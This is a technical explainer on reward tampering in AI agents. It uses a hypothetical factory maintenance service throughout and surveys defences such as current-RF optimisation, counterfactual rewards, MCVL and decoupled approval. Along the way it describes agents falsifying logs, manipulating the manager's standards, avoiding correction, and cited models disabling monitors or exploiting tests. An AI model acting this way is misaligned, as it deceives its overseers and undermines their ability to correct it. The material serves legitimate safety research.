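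| What the path runs through | Rating on day 1 | Rating on day 35, service off after day 0 | Rating on day 35, service still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, then log (honest) | Closed | Open: mechanics follow the plan | Open: the service also orders parts and answers questions |
| Recording rules, then log | Closed | Open if staff carry out the plan's instructions | Open: the service can also relabel individual stops |
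| Manager's standards | Open while the manager reads | Open: the text can keep influencing the manager | Open: the service can also send new messages |
| Stored rating, bypassing the judgement | Open for a few hours | Open only if a person or program acts on the plan | Open through the service's account |
| Permissions for later tampering | Closed | Closed | Open |

### Which paths survive a shutdown

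If the developer switches the service off on the evening of day 0, the second square disappears, along with every arrow into and out of it. The service can no longer relabel a stop, write to the manager or log in to the database, and a permission that only the service could use becomes worthless.

The information links disappear as well. While the service is running, it can watch the log fill up and tamper only if the month is going badly. After the shutdown, any tampering has to be in the plan already, before anyone knows how the machines will do. The manager and the mechanics then have weeks to notice an instruction to raise the thresholds, even in months when honest work would have earned a 5 anyway. Hiding the log from a running service would have some of the same effect.

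The path through the manager's standards is the hardest to close. Suppose page 1 of the plan says "Ten stops a month is typical for machines of this age." That sentence can affect how the manager reads the log on day 35, even though the service has been off for five weeks. Passwords and a signed copy of the rating don't prevent this. One way to delete the arrow is to have someone who has never seen or discussed the plan rate the log, but that person would probably find it harder to judge whether a quiet month was due to the plan or to luck.

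The path through the recording rules is easier to block. The plan can't change a threshold by itself, so a standing rule that mechanics refuse any instruction about alarms or log categories would remove the arrow if they followed it.

### What the drawing leaves out

The test gives only a yes or no answer, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. A database that an agent could tamper with on 2% of days has the same diagram as one it could tamper with once in a thousand years. In the earlier worked illustration, a 30% chance of detection was enough to make tampering not worthwhile, but it would not remove any arrows from the diagram. A reviewer therefore needs the diagram to find the paths and a calculation to decide which are worth closing.

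The diagram shows which paths are available to a trained system, but not how often the system takes them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, but in under 1% of cases. The review warns that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

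A missing arrow is a strong claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. In much of their analysis, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A program on a locked server might satisfy this assumption, but the manager doesn't, because they also run the factory. If they come to believe that ten breakdowns a month is normal, they may cut the overtime budget for repairs, which adds an arrow from the manager's standards to the condition of the machines. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the intended task is fixed, so the designer would have to add a node to represent any change in the manager's own wishes during the wait, like the change in Bob's wishes in the conspiracy-theory example.

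Even when the diagram has the right arrows, an agent can influence a variable it has no incentive to influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) studied this in the simulated news service where context swapping had failed. They trained the recommender as if its choices had no effect on users' preferences, which removed its incentive to change them. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

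Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a variable safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for the code of a reward function. The assumption is more doubtful for a manager who reads the same service's plans every month and could get used to the outlook in them without any persuasion.

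In another of their examples, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. An agent trained to ignore the benefit of moving the person takes the long path and gets a reward of 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path too. Similarly, a service without an incentive to raise the alarm thresholds might still exploit thresholds that a mechanic raised by mistake, and skip repairs that no longer show in the log.

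Armstrong and Gorman raise a more serious objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They imagine a game company whose AI picks opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. If a new player loses to an expert using a mace, the player overrates maces and buys one. To stop the AI from arranging such losses, the designers train it on what players would have bought if their ranking of the weapons had never changed.

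Watching the expert also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the AI's data, the false ranking and the new skill always appear together, so the AI can't tell which causes the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it predicts that players would buy the mace even with their old ranking, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces. One of the researchers behind the graphical test replied that the test captures instrumental goals and was not meant to rule out side effects. The answer was that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. This seems right for any system that learns its causal model from data, because the learned model can attribute the same influence to another variable after a designer deletes the arrow from the diagram.

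The diagrams also assume an agent that maximises the reward shown, which a learning algorithm may not do. In actor-critic training, for example, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores each one immediately. The path from action to score doesn't pass through the later state of the world, so the single-agent test shows no incentive to control that state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that in practice the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned to predict the reward that follows. The rating predictor described earlier would act as such a critic. A diagram of its day-1 score has no path through the log, yet training on that score can still reward raising alarm thresholds.

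*Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a gap that concerns habits instead of single actions. In its example, the first agent's action affects only the second agent's reward, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's reward. No directed path leads from the first agent's action to its own reward, but its decision rule, or how it generally chooses, can still affect that reward because the second agent can adapt to the rule. The paper leaves open which agents learn to exploit this. In the factory, the service might dispute every low rating at length after the rating is final. No single complaint raises the score it is about, but after a year the manager may start giving 4s to avoid the argument.

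## Scoring plans with the reward function held before the delay

The manager's standards can change while they wait for the breakdown log, and if the service is rated by the new standards, it gains by changing them. In one family of remedies, the agent judges its plans with the reward function in force when it chooses, even if that function later changes. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their goal.

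Suppose the agent chooses at time k and the episode ends at time m. In the notation of the causal diagram, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

and a current-RF agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over future states, so a current-RF agent still has a reason to keep the machines running in week four. But Θₖ already exists when the agent acts, so the agent can't change it. The current-RF sum doesn't include later versions of the reward function, so changing them brings no direct gain.

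Suppose the manager on day 0 would give a 3 for nine breakdowns and a 5 for three. If the service persuades the manager that nine is excellent, the day-35 rating rises to 5, but nine breakdowns still score a 3 under the day-0 standards. To score higher under those standards, the service has to lower the number of breakdowns recorded in the log, either by making repairs or by falsifying the log.

The agent needs a way to find out what reward the current reward function would give to a state that hasn't happened yet. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this query access. They tested the idea in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld where the agent could push around a word that set the reward. The current-RF agent had one value function that predicted the number of rocks in the goal area and another that predicted the number of diamonds,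 and it maximised whichever the current word called for. A standard agent learned to move the word and collected more observed reward, while the current-RF agent left the word alone and did much better at gathering diamonds. The researchers expect most algorithms that plan with a world model to be fairly easy to convert to this approach, and algorithms without one to be harder.

In the factory, the developer can't ask the manager to rate a thousand imaginary logs, but could train a reward model on ratings from before day 0 and store a copy. On day 42 the stored copy scores the closed log, and the developer trains the service on that score. The developer uses the manager's day-35 rating to train the next version of the reward model, which scores only later plans. If the developer rescores the old plan with the newer model, the service again has an incentive to influence the manager.

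### Agents that plan for their own correction

A current-RF agent changes its aims whenever its reward function changes, so it can undo its own work. It might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the next ten clearing them out. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they take this time-inconsistency (TI) into account when they plan.

A TI-considering agent does. It foresees that a new reward function will give it new aims, which is bad by the standards it holds now. The relevant path in the diagram is

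action now → next reward function → next action → later state → reward under the present function

Claim 2 in the paper is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. In the rocks and diamonds example, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent does not change the parameter tiles, but it avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. Avoiding the user is itself a form of tampering, so this variant replaces one kind of tampering with another.

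A TI-ignoring agent picks each action as if it would control all its later actions and still hold its present aims. By Claim 3, it has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. In the gridworld, the user stands directly in its way, so it gets corrected and then gathers diamonds. Such an agent may still know that its reward function will change. For example, a TI-ignoring service may know that the manager will reconsider. An older classification, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), includes "ignorant" agents, which plan as though they could not modify themselves, but the paper notes that an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could optimise the same objective.

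The claims depend on three assumptions:

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which, as noted earlier, isn't true of the manager's standards. Both claims need this.
- **State-based.** The reward at each step depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is running by then. Both claims need this too.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Only Claim 2 needs this, because a TI-considering agent might otherwise change the function to learn from the user's reaction.

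The lack of privacy matters even if the service is scored using the stored day-0 standards. If the service frightens the manager about the state of the machines, the manager buys more spare parts, the machines run better and the score goes up. Freezing the standards removes the service's reason to make the manager lenient, but may give it a reason to make the manager anxious.

TI-ignoring looks like the better choice when late feedback is meant to correct mistakes, but a TI-ignoring agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents. A developer may also get one variant without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, are naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

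Hudson (2025) found in *Corrigibility Transformation* that even very simple trained agents can resist correction. In one gridworld, an agent earned a reward of 1 for every fruit, ripe or unripe, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. A standard actor-critic agent rejected about 95% of the updates. When Hudson removed the option to reject them, the agent mostly avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 on average, down from 7.8. A service that can't refuse a correction might likewise avoid whatever prompts the manager to make one.

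Hudson's own remedy rewards each action according to the agent's prediction of how much of the original reward the action would bring if the agent refused updates, and adds a bonus for accepting them. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before taking it. These agents accepted updates about 98% of the time. Agents given a large bonus for being updated accepted them nearly as often (96%), but they passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for an update. Hudson also described such a goal to three language models in their prompts. The models then disabled a monitor 1% of the time, down from 73%, but they still exploited the flawed coding tests about 92% of the time, so accepting correction did not make them do the task properly.

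### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks correction. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would keep collecting rocks. Another approach gives the agent a reason to find out what the user wants without letting it influence the answer.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the difference between discovering a goal and influencing it with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth a reward of 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent determines the goal, so a reward-maximising child asks the mother. Armstrong and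 colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

They also define a weaker property, "unriggable", which requires only that the agent's actions leave the expected reward function unchanged, but this doesn't rule out manipulation. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, but the agent swaps anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A reviewer who checked only that the manager's standards hadn't drifted on average would miss this manipulation.

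Direct learning is one of two ways Everitt and colleagues describe to build an uninfluenceable process. The agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and everything the user provides as evidence about it. According to Claim 4, under versions of the three assumptions adapted to that evidence, the agent's only instrumental goal for the evidence is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible. In the factory, it would gain nothing from a 5 obtained by persuasion, provided it knew how little such a 5 reveals.

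That proviso is hard to meet because the agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from data how ratings relate to it. The designer has to specify the likelihood, which is the probability of each rating given what the manager really wants and what the service has done. For illustration, suppose the service starts with a 50% probability that ten breakdowns a month are acceptable. The designer assumes that a plan with ten breakdowns gets a rating of 5 with probability 0.8 if they are acceptable and 0.1 if not. After a 5, the service raises its probability to 89%. But if persuasion had already made a 5 equally likely in both cases, the probability should have stayed at 50%. A common likelihood assumes the user is roughly rational, which fits poorly once someone has manipulated the user. The service could also make the opposite error and dismiss a real correction as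 uninformative.

With the second construction, the counterfactual reward function, the designer does not have to specify the likelihood by hand. The designer picks a "safe policy" meant to have little influence on the user. The agent then estimates how the user would have updated the reward function if it had followed the safe policy, and uses that estimate to score what actually happens. In the factory, the safe policy might be to deliver a bare list of jobs and send no messages. The service's plan would then get the rating that a manager who had received only this list from the service would give the real log. The service can learn to predict this rating from data if the manager's judgement works in a stable way across the two situations. Months in which the service sends no messages would supply some of the data. Claim 5 is that, under the original three assumptions, the agent's only instrumental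 goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

| Agent | Reward function that scores its plans | Behavior in rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is running at each later step | Makes both parameters positive and collects everything |
| Current-RF, TI-considering | The present one | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | The present one | Meets the user on its way and gathers diamonds |
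| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from evidence | Goes to the user at once and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that would exist under the safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

Unlike Claim 3, Claims 4 and 5 allow the agent to have an incentive to seek information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A maintenance service might pester the manager with questionnaires, or let a machine break down to find out how upset the manager gets. Both constructions can also need a lot of computation.

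Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the developer could turn the learning off and make the service follow a fixed reward function, and the service would have no incentive to prevent this.

### Protecting the reward function's input

All of these agents can still profit from a false log if the log is the reward function's only input. Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to base reward on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. They state in Claim 7 that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering, because it can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward one step up, one step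 right and then standing still. This has little practical use, since anyone who can write that reward function could write the policy instead. A more usable version would give the manager, or the model of the manager's standards, a record of everything the service did. Either could then take the twelve relabelled stops into account when judging a log with no breakdowns.

The second remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens may still believe that the goal area is empty, because it remembers taping the picture. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also proves that, in its formal setting, such an agent will not rewrite its utility function to delude itself. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when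 doing so strictly increases value by its present standards.

Belief-based rewards also have a time-inconsistency problem, because the predictive model that produces the beliefs can change. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), while a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9). Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model.

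This approach could suit the maintenance service, which plans from live sensor readings and so estimates bearing wear itself. Relabelling a stop in the log doesn't change that estimate. But the reward function has to read the estimate correctly, which is hard when it is a pattern of numbers inside a large neural network. Asking the service to report its estimate would not be equivalent, because training can push the report upward too. The observations must also reveal at some point whether the task succeeded. If no sensor covers a machine, the service's estimate for it may be no better than the log.

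### Filtering what the agent learns from

Many practical algorithms don't plan with a reward function that they can query. They learn from experienced rewards how valuable each action is, so a tampered reward changes the agent's values as soon as the agent trains on it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapt current-RF optimisation to such learners. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent and decides whether to let it in:

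1. The agent acts and observes a reward. If a learned reward model predicted roughly that reward, the experience goes straight into the training data.
2. Otherwise MCVL makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while on the existing data, the other on the same data plus the new experience.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states. The present reward model scores each step, and the present value function estimates what follows the last one.
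4. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well, the agent keeps the experience. If not, MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

The training in step 2 can be long, with 5,000 updates per copy in the default gridworld settings. A version that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one update visibly changed the policy, the value function already assigned a high value to the new behavior.

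The guarantees depend on how accurate the scoring is. Suppose the score of each copy lies within ε of its true expected return on the intended task. Then MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With rollouts of n steps, discount factor γ, and maximum errors e_R in the reward model and e_Q in the value function,

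ε ≤ e_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × e_Q

With the gridworld settings of n = 30 and γ = 0.95, and made-up errors of 0.02 and 1, ε is about 0.53, so the guarantee covers only drops larger than about 1.06. Opryshko and colleagues expect better in practice because the two copies share most of their scoring errors. Still, nobody can measure ε without knowing the intended reward, and the guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so it doesn't stop many small losses from adding up.

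They tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with 10 runs for each.

| Task | Unintended source of reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
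| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | +50 for holding the arm's tip in one small region for 15 frames |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | A faulty-sensor bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | A faulty-sensor bonus for running fast with the front close to the ground |

The ordinary learners exploited the unintended rewards. In all seven cases, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. Training with MCVL took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah. MCVL also needs some initial data free of hacking. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in a safe version of the environment were enough for every run, but without any such steps, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

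Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They froze the reward model after the initial training, dropped the filter and let the agent learn from the frozen model's rewards. This is close to giving the factory's service a stored copy of the manager's day-0 standards. It did surprisingly well, matching the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, 9 of 10 runs did worse than the worst oracle run. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. A designer could reasonably try the frozen copy first and add the filter if the copy proves unreliable.

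The filter would be hard to run in the factory. Step 3 needs a simulator of a month's production that tracks the real condition of the machines, since a simulator that tracked only the log would be wrong whenever the log was. In Tomato Watering, MCVL likewise worked only with a world model whose predictions the bucket could not distort. Slow persuasion could also stay below the threshold in step 1, which in the gridworlds was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to a tenth of a point on the manager's scale. If the manager rated in decimals and grew almost that much more lenient with every monthly plan, the ratings could rise by about a point in a year without triggering a check, as long as the reward model kept up with them.

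### When the late rating contains new information

The manager waits partly to learn. Suppose that on day 20 they discover that a stop on the packing line costs ten times as much as any other stop, because trucks leave half empty. The plan produced only three breakdowns, but all were on the packing line, so the manager rates it 2. Under the day-0 standards, which count every stop equally, it would get a 5.

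A developer who trains on the stored standards now reinforces a bad plan. The same happens with next month's plan, delivered on day 30, if the new reward model isn't ready until day 42. A TI-considering service that foresaw the change would have a reason to keep the shipping figures from the manager. A direct learner handles the case best, at least in theory, because it can allow on day 0 that some stops may matter more than others, and then learn from the 2 which ones do.

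The result of the counterfactual method depends on how the manager found out about the half-empty trucks. If they would have noticed anyway, the counterfactual rating includes the discovery. If they noticed only because mechanics recorded delayed shipments as part of the service's plan, a manager left alone would never have known, so the service ignores a correction that its own good work made possible. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to scoring an AI by the preferences people would have had without it, because doing so gives up any improvement the AI could bring about.

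MCVL might discard the rating. A rating of 2 where the reward model predicted a 5 triggers the check. The copy that learns from the 2 protects the packing line but accepts more stops elsewhere, so it scores worse when all stops count alike. Similarly, in one MCVL experiment, a variant that discarded every experience with a surprising reward, without the comparison, failed to reach the best performance because it also threw out useful data.

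Earlier standards can also be wrong because they were already influenced. If the service spent last year persuading the manager that ten breakdowns are normal, freezing the standards in January preserves that belief. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not help, since a person who has already been influenced may repeat the influenced preference. They add that an AI serving even a sincere early preference can push someone toward a life they will dislike. In their example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it.

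How much information the developer loses depends on what the frozen standards refer to. If the day-0 rule had been to minimise the cost of lost production, it would have accounted for the discovery about the trucks, and the old standards would have given the plan a low score too. A broader rule therefore keeps more of what the delay reveals, but it also needs more records, such as shipping figures and cost estimates, and the service may be able to falsify those as well.

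## Asking for feedback on actions the agent did not take

Freezing the manager's standards removes the service's reason to change them, but it also discards what the manager learns during the wait. Decoupled approval lets the manager keep learning. Each month the service drafts two plans independently. The mechanics carry out one, the manager rates the other, and the developer trains the service on that rating. If the plan the mechanics carry out puts the manager in a generous mood, the other plan gets the higher rating, so training doesn't reward the service for causing the mood.

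### From approval-directed agents to independent queries

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest estimate. The overseer would already consider an action's long-term consequences when rating it, so the agent doesn't need to plan for later rewards. In a more concrete version, the agent carries out most actions unreviewed, but occasionally sends a description of an action to a human for scoring instead of taking it.

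Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with false rewards. In their example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot learns about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence against the false reading.

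If corruption can take any form, no agent can do well. The proof pairs each world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a second world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. Some pattern of corruption makes the two worlds look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true reward averages exactly 1/2 per step over the pair. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering is false or the reward for baking cakes is. Even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible when only two states give false readings.

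More varied evidence helps. Suppose the agent can learn about one state's reward from another state, and at most q states give false readings. If it can check a state's reward from more than 2q states, the majority reading is correct. With q = 1, three states are enough. In the factory example, managers at three plants could rate the same plan, and the majority would be right if the service had influenced at most one of them and the others always agreed.

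Uesato and colleagues combined these ideas in 2020 in a method called decoupled approval. In Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' design, the agent gets feedback on a randomly chosen state. With decoupled approval, it instead gets feedback on an action in its current situation, as Christiano's agents do, so the feedback concerns situations that the agent meets. The agent samples this query action from the same policy as the action it takes, but independently of that action. Uesato and colleagues note a similarity to Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracles", question-answering systems that train only on feedback about answers the human supervisor has not seen.

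### Approval before the action

A simpler protection is to score each action before the agent carries it out, as with the manager's day-1 rating. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval. The designer can also let the agent do nothing if the score is too low.

They consider this scheme impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step. This is a serious problem for a robot that moves many times a second, but a minor one for a service that writes one plan a month. The manager could easily rate each plan before work starts, though not each of the service's replies to mechanics. Decoupled approval removes the wait because the supervisor can rate queries later, while the agent keeps working.

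Decoupled approval also removes a safeguard. A manager who rates the mechanics' plan in advance can stop it if it is dangerous. Under decoupled approval, the manager may never read the plan that the mechanics follow. A developer who wants both decoupled approval and the safeguard could have an engineer check that plan for safety and keep the engineer's verdict out of training.

### Corrupt feedback decision processes

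Kumar and colleagues provide the formal setting, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, or CFMDP. It extends the usual model of states, actions and rewards with a set of possible queries, a set of possible feedback and a corruption function c. Each step t runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ.
2. The evaluator produces the true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
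3. The action moves the environment to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent observes D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), which may differ from the true feedback.

The designer chooses the function δ (delta), which can supply rewards, demonstrations or approval. With approval, the query is an action, and δ gives a higher number to whichever action the evaluator prefers in that state. Training is then myopic, with a discount factor of 0. The designer judges the agent on true reward, which the agent never sees.

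Corruption depends on the state after the action, so an action can change the feedback that arrives just after it. In ordinary approval training, the query is the action taken, Kₜ = Aₜ, so an action can raise its own score.

Since no method works against every corruption function, Uesato and colleagues assume a particular kind, which they call additive and query-independent:

c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ

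Each state s has a fixed offset cₛ that shifts all feedback by the same amount. For example, a button might add 5 to whatever score comes next. The agent's action can affect the offset by leading to a different state, but the query can't.

### The policy-gradient algorithm and its proof

Decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG) requires only a small change to a standard algorithm. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and α for the learning rate.

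1. Choose starting parameters θ.
2. Repeat the following steps until training ends.
3. Observe the current state s.
4. Draw an action a from the policy π(·|s), and draw a query k independently from the same policy.
5. Carry out a, which leads to the next state s′, and receive the possibly corrupted approval of k, d̃ = δ(s, k) + cₛ′.
6. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇log π(k|s).

The gradient ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. High feedback on k therefore makes the agent more likely to choose k in future, both as a query and as an action. Setting k = a in step 4 turns the algorithm back into ordinary approval training.

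To see what the offset does, take the average of the update over many repetitions in the same state, leaving out α:

E[d̃ ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[cₛ′] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The first term is the update that uncorrupted approval would give. The second contains all the corruption. It splits into a product because the offset depends on the action a, the gradient depends on the query k, and the agent draws the two independently. The last factor is always zero:

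E[∇log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = Σ ∇π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

Here Σ is over all possible queries. Their probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the corruption term averages to zero however large the offset is. The split fails in ordinary approval training because the same action determines both the offset and the gradient.

Decoupled approval only requires the evaluator to rate the honest action above the tampering one on its merits, even if they don't recognise the tampering. But if the manager thinks a plan to raise the alarm thresholds is a sensible technical adjustment, the service will learn to raise them.

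Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a policy that chooses between two fixed expert policies, the average update never lowers true approval. The proof doesn't cover the whole course of training, and they can't prove that a neural network reaches the best policy.

To ensure independence, the factory's service should write the two drafts in separate runs with no shared memory, and a coin toss should decide afterwards which draft the manager rates. If the service had access to this choice while writing, it could learn to write careful plans for the manager and careless ones for the mechanics.

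### A worked example

Suppose the agent chooses between an honest action and a tampering action, each with probability one half. The evaluator's true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for the tampering action, but taking the tampering action adds 5 to any feedback that arrives.

Ordinary approval training always asks about the action taken. The honest action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 0 + 5 = 5, so training favors tampering. Decoupled approval produces four equally likely cases:

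| | Agent takes the honest action | Agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query about the honest action | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Query about the tampering action | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tampering raises both averages by 2.5, so the honest action stays ahead by 1. This lead is the same for any probability of tampering p, because the averages are 1 + 5p for the honest action and 5p for the other.

The size of the offset does affect how fast the agent learns. Suppose one parameter controls the probability of tampering through the usual logistic curve. When α is 1, the average update lowers that parameter by 0.25 with or without the offset. But the individual updates in the four cases above are −0.5, −3, 0 and +2.5, and their variance is 61 times what it would be without corruption. The developer would need about 61 times as many ratings to estimate the right direction equally well. Subtracting a running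 average of past ratings reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining noise is a bigger problem for a factory with monthly plans, which collects twelve ratings a year, than for a simulated agent that can collect millions.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, estimates each action's approval and moves that estimate toward the observed feedback each time it queries that action. Without a further correction, it can learn to tamper even though the query never affects the offset.

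Uesato and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two actions. The honest action has an approval of 1 and the tampering action has an approval of 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the feedback on either action. While the agent favors tampering, it usually both takes and asks about the tampering action, so the estimate for tampering stays near 10. It seldom asks about the honest action, so that estimate rises slowly toward 11. When the honest estimate passes the tampering estimate, the agent switches to honest actions and the extra 10 disappears. The agent now asks about the honest action on most steps, so the honest estimate quickly falls below the tampering estimate again.

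The policy at each moment influences both the action and the query, which makes it a confounder. Action and query are independent given the current policy, but they are correlated over the whole of training because the policy changes.

The remedy is to divide the learning rate by the probability of the query, a technique called importance sampling:

learning rate = α₀ / (M × π(k|s))

M counts visits to the state, and α₀ is a constant. An action the agent queries 5% of the time gets a step 20 times as large as one it queries every time. On average, all the actions' estimates then move at the same rate as each other in both corrupted and uncorrupted periods, so the offset cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between two estimates converges to the true difference in approval. DA-PG needs no separate correction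 because the gradient of the log probability already divides by the probability.

Each method ran 100 times from random starting estimates. The estimates favored the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs of DA-QL, 15 runs of DA-QL without the correction, and no runs of ordinary approval Q-learning. A reviewer who looked only for a causal path from query to offset would have passed the uncorrected version.

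### Tampering that favors itself

Uesato and colleagues think the convenient assumption that corruption is additive and query-independent is too strong for many real settings. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter was also uneasy about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. The worked example shows how much depends on the form of corruption, and the table compares three forms, listing the honest action's figure before the tampering action's.

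| What taking the tampering action does | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval, p = 1/2 | Honest lead under decoupling, any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to any feedback | 1 against 5 | 3.5 against 2.5 | 1 |
| Replaces any feedback with a 5 | 1 against 5 | 3 against 2.5 | 1 − p |
| Adds 5 only to feedback about tampering | 1 against 5 | 1 against 2.5 | 1 − 5p |

Overwriting every stored rating with a 5 belongs in the middle row. Decoupling still favors honesty even though this tampering isn't additive, but the margin shrinks as tampering becomes more common. At p = 1, every rating is a 5 and the agent learns nothing.

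Uesato and colleagues call actions like the one in the bottom row self-aggrandizing. The agent gets the extra 5 only when it both takes the tampering action and asks about it, so the average feedback on tampering is 5p. When p is one half, that average is 2.5, and tampering gets the higher feedback. The average update makes tampering more likely when p is above 0.2 and less likely when p is below 0.2.

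The threshold is the approval gap divided by the boost. A boost of 50 would lower it to 2%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. A developer is therefore better off starting with a system that seldom tampers than trying to fix one that already does. Even then, a run of unlucky updates could push the policy above the threshold.

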